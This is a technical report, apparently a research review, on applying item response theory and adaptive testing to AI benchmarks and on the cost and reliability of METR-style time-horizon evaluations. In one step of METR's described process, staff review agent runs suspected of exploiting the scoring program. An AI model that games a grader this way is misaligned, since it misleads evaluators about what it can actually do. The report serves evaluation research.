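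Two other projects had similar results. Fluid Benchmarking, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, calibrated its items on 102 AI systems and gives tests of a fixed length. Bulut credits it with lower variance and higher validity, and Li and colleagues note that its selection rule greatly reduced the number of low-quality items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 systems. It reports that selected items estimated scores on the full benchmarks with less error than random subsets of the same size, and that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several of the benchmarks.

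### A live test

In a replay, the answers on the short test are a subset of the answers used to judge it. If a system got an item on the short test right by luck, that luck counts in both results, so they agree more than results from two separate tests would.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 AI systems live. Each system answered all 2,815 multiple-choice questions in a bank used for Chinese medical students, then took a separate adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate reached 0.3. The adaptive tests used about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank, and their ability estimates correlated with the full results at 0.988. More than 40,000 students supplied the data used to calibrate the questions. The questions are not public, so AI systems are unlikely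 to have seen them in training.

The correlation is high partly because the systems varied so widely, from half a billion to more than 120 billion parameters. With a standard error of 0.3, a correlation of 0.988 implies that abilities had a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the standard deviation were only 0.5, as it might be for someone choosing between leading systems, the same test would give a correlation of about 0.86.

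It is also unclear how much the adaptation contributed. Zheng and colleagues compared adaptive with random selection in simulations, but not in the live test. The questions were unusually alike. Their difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.20, and their discriminations were nearly all close to 1. For a system of average ability, a random question from this bank is almost as well matched as the best one. A standard error of 0.3 requires around 40 well-matched questions of this kind, so the short test is mostly evidence that this level of precision requires little data.

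### Calibration with few test takers

A human exam can have tens of thousands of test takers and a few thousand questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have more questions than AI systems to answer them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an IRT model to 41,871 items using answers from only 12 AI systems. In July 2026, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether the usual tools work on such data.

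Real benchmark data can't answer this directly, because nobody knows an item's true difficulty. Jiang and colleagues therefore took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated the answers under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation tools recovered the known values:

- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that make the answers most probable, averaged over an assumed distribution of abilities.
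- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large sample from the posterior distribution of all the parameters.
- Variational inference replaces that posterior with a simpler distribution that is quicker to fit.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator, which Zhou and colleagues developed, uses a pair of neural networks, one for the AI systems and one for the items.

A simulation study compared the tools across 18,000 conditions, recording whether each could finish the analysis and how reliable its rankings, predicted scores and item parameters were. The classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI systems or when abilities were far from normally distributed. The worst case is therefore a large benchmark taken by few AI systems, which is common.

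Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover item parameters well. The rough calculation in the next table shows why a small sample affects the discrimination estimates most. It gives the standard errors for an item of average difficulty with a true discrimination of 1, assuming that abilities are already known and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

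| AI systems used for calibration | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 30 systems, a true discrimination of 1 could easily come out as 0.5 or 1.5, which differ ninefold in Fisher information.

Clustered abilities cause a separate problem. Suppose that 15 of the 30 systems have an ability of −3, the other 15 have an ability of +3, and an item has a difficulty of 0. There is a 23% chance that every weak system fails the item and every strong system passes it. The best-fitting discrimination is then infinite, and the difficulty could be almost anywhere between the two groups.

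*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a two-parameter model fitted to data from 15 AI systems failed to converge after two million function evaluations. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. A simpler model, with one discrimination value shared by all items, converged and kept the original ranking.

Other researchers are more optimistic about small samples. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 AI systems stayed stable when any one system was left out. This is a weak test, since any two of those fits share ten of their 11 systems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) describes a stronger test on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Difficulties estimated from two separate groups of 500 systems correlated at 0.992. If the error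 variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of systems, difficulties from two groups of 30 would correlate at about 0.88, and those from two groups of 12 at about 0.75.

A thousand AI systems may include far fewer independent test takers. The thousand systems in the MMLU study covered only 50 combinations of family and size. Balkır and colleagues got 68 sets of answers from 17 calibration systems by running each at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. But Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same system repeatedly may reduce noise but does not create new test takers. They propose using the probability that a system gives to the correct option instead of just whether it was right. In their simulations, a test taker who supplied probabilities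 improved the calibration more than one who supplied only right or wrong answers. However, these probabilities are not available for every system, and a system that reasons before it answers may have none that can be used directly.

In 2025, Sang Truong and colleagues at Stanford proposed another approach, which predicts a question's difficulty from its text. It builds on the Rasch model and the two phases, calibration and adaptive testing, that Stanford AI Lab's *Reliable and Efficient* outlines. The researchers call it amortized because the work of training the predictor is spread over all later questions. Adding new items then takes little work, but the predictions introduce their own errors.

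Jiang and colleagues set out the sample sizes and diagnostics needed for trustworthy use. They recommend, among other things, simulating answers from the fitted model and checking whether the same procedure recovers its parameters. Bulut did this with 160 simulated leaderboards. The estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96, even though each leaderboard had only 27 or 54 test takers.

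This does not contradict the July 2026 results, because Bulut's model does not estimate discriminations and the simulated data followed that model exactly. Random errors in difficulty also have little effect on an ability estimate. Over 25 items, independent errors of 0.40 average out to 0.08, while the test's standard error is at least 0.4 when the discrimination is 1. A tester with 30 calibration systems can therefore run a useful adaptive test with a Rasch model, but should not trust a separate discrimination estimate for each item.

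### Items that look good by chance

Adaptive selection makes errors in discrimination worse, because it picks the items with the highest estimates, and some of those estimates are high by luck. Suppose 500 items of equal difficulty all have a true discrimination of 1, and a tester calibrates them on 30 systems. The 25 items with the highest estimates will have an average estimated discrimination of about 2. The tester will believe that these items carry four times as much information as they do, and the reported standard error will be half the true one. With 1,000 calibration systems, the reported standard error would be only about 15% too small.

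If item discriminations are overestimated, a test that stops at a set precision will stop too early. ATLAS picks at random from the top five items, which spreads use across more items, but the discriminations of all five may be overestimated. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) proposes accounting for uncertainty in item parameters when choosing items, so that a high but uncertain discrimination counts for less. A tester can also choose items using half of the calibration systems and re-estimate the items' discriminations from the other half.

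The simplest protection is to give all items the same discrimination, as Bulut and Balkır and colleagues do. This ignores real differences between items, since a two-parameter model, which lets discrimination vary, fitted SWE-bench Verified better. But the ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995, so using the simpler model made very little difference to them.

Some discriminations are negative, meaning stronger AI systems do worse on the item than weaker ones. Li and colleagues found this for 3 to 6% of the items in their five benchmarks and attribute it to annotation errors. If the answer key is wrong, systems that answer correctly are marked wrong. Such items can be especially harmful in an adaptive test, because information depends on the square of the discrimination, so −1.5 counts as much as +1.5. A Rasch model would even raise a system's estimated ability when its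 answer matches the incorrect key.

Li and colleagues removed every item whose correlation with total scores was below 0.1, and Balkır and colleagues removed those with a negative correlation. This filter is reliable with thousands of calibration systems, but with 17, a sound item with a true correlation of 0.3 would show a negative correlation about one time in eight, and the tester would discard it.

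### New systems on old items

Calibration measures how hard the items were for earlier AI systems, but different items may be hard for a new system from another developer. Balkır and colleagues tested this by calibrating on 14 systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google and then ranking one each from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen family and Amazon. The adaptive test averaged a τ of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items. The fixed subset ranked the three systems perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but roughly reversed their order on both versions of TruthfulQA, where the adaptive test scored 0.57 and 0.87. These figures are rough because there were only three systems to rank, but they suggest that difficulty carries over between families better than discrimination does.

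This experiment did not include a system stronger than all those used for calibration, although testers of new AI systems often face this situation. The most informative items for such a system are ones that few or none of its predecessors solved, and their difficulties are the least certain. If half of 100 equally able systems solve an item, its difficulty has a standard error of 0.2. If only two solve it, the standard error is 0.7. If none do, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty. In SWE-bench Verified, 27 of the 500 tasks had not been solved by any submission. Bulut's random groups also mixed old and new submissions, so the experiment did not show how well difficulties estimated from earlier systems apply to later ones.

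Items can also become easier if their answers end up in training data. If every item became easier by the same amount, a new system's ability estimate would rise by that amount, and nothing in its answers would distinguish this from real progress. If only some items leaked, a system would succeed on hard items while failing easier ones, and a check for improbable answer patterns could reveal the leak. Balkır and colleagues recommend recalibrating periodically. This reduces the savings, because their method already needs about 70 evaluations per dataset to save as much as the first calibration used.

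### One number for uneven skills

An IRT model with a single ability assumes that a system that does better on some items will tend to do better on all of them. Suppose a system has an ability of +1 in algebra and −1 in geometry. A test with equal numbers of algebra and geometry items would put its overall ability near zero. If the algebra items are more informative, an adaptive test could select mostly those and put it close to +1, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the effect of topic on the result.

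*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that three factors were needed to explain most of the differences between AI systems on its eight benchmarks: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Zheng and colleagues found one dominant factor in the students' answers to their medical questions, but not in the AI systems' answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that few studies use statistical models that include several abilities, and that systematic checks for items that favour one family of systems have barely begun.

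A tester can require a minimum number of items from each topic or estimate a separate ability for each, but both make the test longer. When Li and colleagues ran ATLAS on each MMLU subject separately, college chemistry had only 77 usable items, and the test used all of them in trying to reach a standard error of 0.1. Relaxing the target to 0.3 cut the number to 18 but raised the average error from 0.03 to 0.12.

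### Comparing systems that took different tests

An adaptive test gives stronger systems harder items, so all systems tend to answer a similar share correctly. Comparing them therefore depends entirely on the items' calibrated difficulties and the IRT model, not on the share of correct answers. On a fixed test, systems answer the same items and can be compared item by item without relying on an IRT model.

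The choice of scoring method can greatly change an individual system's rank. Li and colleagues found two AI systems that both answered 85.3% of HellaSwag questions correctly, but their IRT model ranked one 347th and the other 3,074th. Between 23 and 31% of systems moved by more than ten places when Li and colleagues ranked them by ability instead of accuracy.

Li and colleagues regard this as finer measurement, because the higher-ranked system succeeded on harder items. But harder items do not automatically count for more. In a Rasch model, two systems with the same score on the same items get the same ability estimate, whichever items they got right. In a two-parameter model, items with higher discrimination count for more, regardless of their difficulty. The difference between 347th and 3,074th therefore comes from the estimated discriminations and guess rates, and Li and colleagues had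 no independent measure of ability to show which ranking was closer to the truth.

Bulut's correlation of 0.995 between two IRT models suggests that the choice of model rarely matters for the broad order of systems, though it can still determine the order of close competitors. To check a close result, a tester could include some of the same items in both systems' adaptive tests and see whether their results on those items agree with the difference in estimated ability.

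## Which test design suits AI agents whose hardest tasks are few and costly?

Running the whole suite once is hard to improve on for the strongest AI agents, because only a few dozen tasks are long enough to lie near these agents' thresholds, and any good design has to use nearly all of them. Adaptive testing saves more on weaker systems, where a cheap first round can show that the longest tasks aren't needed.

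### Too few tasks near the threshold

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what the suite can measure. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

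With so few failures, the data only weakly constrain the fitted curve at the long end. If a bootstrap sample leaves out several of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve falls slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. This is why the upper limit is over five times the estimate, while the lower limit is a little under half of it. Single tasks can also change the estimate a great deal. Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, mostly because of four RE-Bench tasks. According to METR's research note, average success on those four rose from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6.

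In May 2026, METR began to call its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. Systems with horizons beyond that length get similar scores. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about 63% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon at 75%. On 31 tasks, that would be 20 successes against 23, and chance alone typically moves the count by two or three.

An adaptive method can't avoid this, because it has to choose from the same 31 tasks. Repeating the tasks can't make up for the shortage either. If runs are as correlated as GPT-5's results suggested, the 31 tasks are worth at most 46 independent runs, however often the tester repeats them. Even if every task were exactly at the threshold of a system with a 12-hour horizon, and the tester knew the slope, the 95% interval for the horizon would run from 4.6 to 31 hours.

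METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. By September, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It relied on much narrower evidence for this, mainly a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and what Anthropic's staff told it in a questionnaire and an interview. A single hard task can show that a system has improved but can't locate a threshold.

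### What new tasks did to the old estimates

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the description or human time of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong systems more precise. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

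The horizons themselves also moved, although the AI systems had not changed.

| AI system | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
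| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older systems' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the task pool without rigid selection criteria.

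METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Of the five systems METR compared, only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores, and both did better with Vivaria. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

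Newsroom America reports that in the update of 20 November 2026, METR added open-ended tasks as well as far longer ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them judged none useful. Such tasks take staff time as well as computing time, because a person has to grade every run.

The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal cites for the new suite is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and different sets of AI systems, so the gap isn't evidence that progress slowed. The update by Kinniment and colleagues has a section on robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty and timing people, on time-horizon diagnostics, and on a method they call MCI modelling. Diagnostics are especially important when a suite has just gained longer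 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the link between human time and difficulty may change on such tasks, and a fit that assumes a straight line can't reveal that change.

### Many runs at once, but few rounds

Adaptive methods from psychophysics were designed for observers who do one trial at a time. In a hearing test, the listener answers within seconds, so choosing each tone based on the last answer adds almost no time. With an AI system, the tester can run a thousand copies in parallel, so a thousand runs can take little longer than the slowest one. But if each task is chosen based on the last result, the runs have to happen one at a time.

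METR's description of an evaluation shows where the time goes:

1. Staff set up access to the new system and try it on a small set of development tasks. They choose the software around it and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability.
2. They launch the thousand or so runs of the test tasks. In theory these finish in about a day.
3. In practice they often have to restart runs, because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.
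4. They check whether the system had enough text budget, and several people review the runs suspected of exploiting the scoring program.

The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Much of that is preparation, repair and review, so halving the number of runs would not halve the elapsed time. Extra rounds would lengthen the process, because a careful adaptive test needs some review after each one. Without it, a tester could choose the wrong next task based on a success that reviewers later disallow. Staff time is already short. METR says its limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems without a time horizon.

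### Five designs on one budget

None of the adaptive tests described in the previous section ran agents live on tasks lasting hours. Bulut's experiment on SWE-bench Verified came closest, but it used stored results, which avoided the time and expense of running agents. This section therefore compares test designs by calculation.

In this example, an AI system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 71 minutes. A run costs $1 plus $5 for every hour the task takes a human, and the results of runs on the same task have a correlation of two thirds. The suite has as many tasks as METR's, with the same numbers of very short and very long ones, but the task lengths are simplified.

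| Human time | Tasks | Success rate | Cost of one run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 66 | 99% | $67 |
| 4 minutes | 35 | 96% | $47 |
| 15 minutes | 35 | 91% | $79 |
| 1 hour | 34 | 82% | $204 |
| 4 hours | 27 | 66% | $567 |
| 16 hours | 31 | 46% | $2,511 |

One run of everything costs just under $3,500, which is the budget for each of these designs:

- **Full suite.** Every task once.
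- **Random subset.** A random half of the tasks at each length, twice each.
- **Two-stage test.** Six tasks at each length up to four hours, then all the remaining tasks of an hour or more.
- **Staircase.** A fresh task each time, four times longer after a success and four times shorter after a failure, until the 16-hour tasks run out.
- **Bayesian selection.** The tasks expected to narrow the 50% horizon most per dollar, chosen in ten batches by an ideal method that already knows roughly where the curve lies.

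The next table gives standard errors for a tester who fits both threshold and slope. Each is a factor by which to multiply or divide the estimate. They assume a logistic curve, exact human times and unrelated tasks, so real errors would be larger.

| Design | Runs | Cost | Error at 50% | Error at 80% | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 228 | $3,470 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Random subset | 228 | $3,470 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1 |
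| Two-stage test | 110 | $3,310 | 1.62 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Staircase | about 70 | $3,120 | 1.64 | 2.35 | about 70 |
| Bayesian selection | 259 | $3,460 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 10 |

Four of the five designs are almost equally precise at 50%, since all four run every 16-hour task. The random subset does worst because it replaces half of the tasks with second runs of the other half. Repeating tasks is a poor use of money in the full suite too. Running every task six times, as METR does, would cost about $20,800 and reduce the error at 50% only from 1.58 to 1.47.

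With the full suite or a random subset, the choice of tasks doesn't bias the estimate, though the estimate can still be wrong if the assumed curve has the wrong shape. With a two-stage test, there is a small risk that the screening round will mislead the tester. The invented system has an 11% chance of succeeding at two or fewer of its six four-hour tasks, and a tester who took such a result at face value might fill the second round with tasks that are too short.

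The staircase has a more serious problem at the top of the suite. After a success at 16 hours it should move to a 64-hour task, but there isn't one, so it stays at 16. Its average level over a long test is then about 5.4 hours, less than half the true threshold. A tester who averaged the turning points, as psychophysicists often do, would badly underestimate the system. Fitting a curve removes that error, but staircases still tend to give slopes that are too steep, and the error at 80% is the largest of the five.

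It is also far too slow. At one run a day, including review, 70 runs take ten weeks. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the result would arrive at about the same time as the next system. Running ten staircases in parallel would take only a week, but each would have seven runs, and the first three would be needed to get from 15 minutes to 16 hours.

Bayesian selection barely beats the full suite because it runs almost the same tasks. It leaves out the 15-minute tasks and spends the savings on second runs of the 10-second ones. For estimating the 50% horizon, a first run of a 10-second task is worth two and a half times as much per dollar as a run of a 16-hour task. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumed logistic curve, on which very easy tasks help determine the slope. The method therefore relies on that curve being right from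 ten seconds to 12 hours, and the easy-task experiment showed that relying on this is unsafe. A tester who uses Bayesian selection should limit how much of the budget can go to tasks far from the threshold.

### Costly tasks last

A tester who wants only the 80% horizon can skip the most expensive tasks. Running each of the 197 tasks of up to four hours once, and none of the 16-hour tasks, cuts the cost by 72%, to $963. The error in the 80% horizon rises only from 1.44 to 1.53. The error in the 50% horizon rises from 1.58 to 2.20, and that estimate becomes an extrapolation.

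This suggests a better two-stage test, with all 197 cheaper tasks in the first round. The tester can stop there if only the 80% horizon matters, or if the system turns out to be weak. For example, with a true 50% horizon of half an hour and the same slope, leaving out the 16-hour tasks raises the error at 50% only from 1.34 to 1.37. If the first round puts the 50% horizon at several hours or more, the tester runs all the long tasks in the second round. A leading system will then have taken the full suite at full price, with an extra round of waiting, so a tester who expects this result would do better to run all the tasks at once.

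Leaving out the easy tasks instead is not worth the small saving. The original two-stage design skips 118 of the 228 tasks but cuts the cost by less than 5%. Skipping them doubles the variance of the 80% horizon, because easy tasks provide much of the information about the slope. It also saves almost no elapsed time, since short runs finish while the long ones are still going.

The easy tasks are also the only ones that can reveal lapses. If the lapse rate is 2%, a single pass through 66 ten-second tasks has a 74% chance of including at least one lapse, compared with 11% for the six in the screening round. Seeing no lapses in six runs therefore tells a tester almost nothing about the ceiling of the curve. METR adds that its error bars would have been very wide without its tasks of 1 to 30 seconds.

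### Choosing which tasks to build

When a suite has too few long tasks, the most useful adaptive choice is which tasks to build next. Suppose the next AI system has a 50% horizon of 48 hours and again a slope of 0.6. On the existing suite, with one run per task, the standard error of its 50% horizon would be a factor of 2.10, and the 95% interval would run from 11 to 206 hours. The next table shows the effect of adding 20 tasks of the same length, each timed on three people who complete it.

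| Length of the 20 new tasks | Error at 50% | Human work needed to time them |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.10 | 0 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.10 | 60 hours |
| 4 hours | 2.06 | 240 hours |
| 16 hours | 1.86 | 960 hours |
| 64 hours | 1.66 | 3,840 hours |

The 64-hour tasks help most for this purpose, and new one-hour tasks would be useless. But timing people on the 64-hour tasks would take one and a half times the 2,529 hours that went into METR's original study, not counting the time of people who fail or give up. METR says building tasks and timing people on them are both extremely expensive, and that it did only as much of each as it needed for a robust result.

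The same 3,840 hours would be enough to time 80 tasks of 16 hours, which would reduce the error slightly further, to 1.59. But the suite would still have no tasks as long as the horizon it was meant to measure. If difficulty levels off or rises more steeply after 16 hours, the estimate would be precise but wrong. A mixture is safer, with most new tasks somewhat below the expected threshold and a few well above it to check the curve.

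Test developers can simulate this choice before they build anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures what the system can do without first reasoning in writing, does this by adding hypothetical benchmarks to the existing ones and repeating the bootstrap. The existing benchmarks alone put the horizon at 7.2 hours, with a lower limit of 13 minutes and no upper limit. Some additions still leave an upper limit of 219 hours, while others bring it down to 1.2 hours. The median estimate also falls, to less than two hours, so an added benchmark can change the estimate as well as its precision.

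Another option is to time people on the 26 long tasks in version 1.1 that have only estimated times. Two successful attempts at each task, at 16 hours per attempt, would take about 830 hours. This would improve precision only a little, since ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals only slightly. The stronger reason to do it is that the experts' estimates may all err in the same direction, which extra AI runs would not reveal.

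The idea of a single task may not apply to very long projects. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but that they can split a month-long software project, which often benefits from it. A year-long project may be little more than a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon would be a poor measure of its limits. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That might suit long projects better, but timing a whole team would cost even more than timing one person.

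### Keeping the trend comparable

Adding tasks to a suite in response to AI progress can distort measurements of that progress. METR says it mostly makes tasks that current systems can't do but may manage within one or two years, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. The bias can be large if developers choose tasks based on whether current systems fail them. Suppose a system solves 14 of the 31 tasks that are 16 hours long. The developers write 30 more, of which it solves 14, and keep only the 16 it fails. Its success rate at 16 hours drops from 45% to 30%. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon implied by these tasks falls from almost 12 hours to less than four. A later system with the same overall ability but different strengths would solve some of those 16 tasks and appear more capable.

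The developers can avoid this by choosing the lengths and subjects of new tasks beforehand and keeping every sound task, whatever current systems score on it. They also need to run older systems on the new tasks while those systems are still available. METR did this for 14 of the 33 systems it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software around them. METR therefore joined its old estimates for the remaining systems to the new estimates for the 14, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

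Nguyen and Fithian suggest a way to show progress that depends less on the longest tasks. They plot the success rate at seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the release date of each AI system. When a suite gains a set of 64-hour tasks, the success rate on four-hour tasks should hardly change, whereas the 50% horizon of a leading system may change a great deal. The curves for 4 and 15 minutes lie close together in their plot, which shows that difficulty barely rises between those lengths, even though the horizon triples over that stretch. The success rate at every fixed length eventually approaches 100% and stops distinguishing between systems, so the plot needs longer tasks too, but it shows clearly when they are needed.
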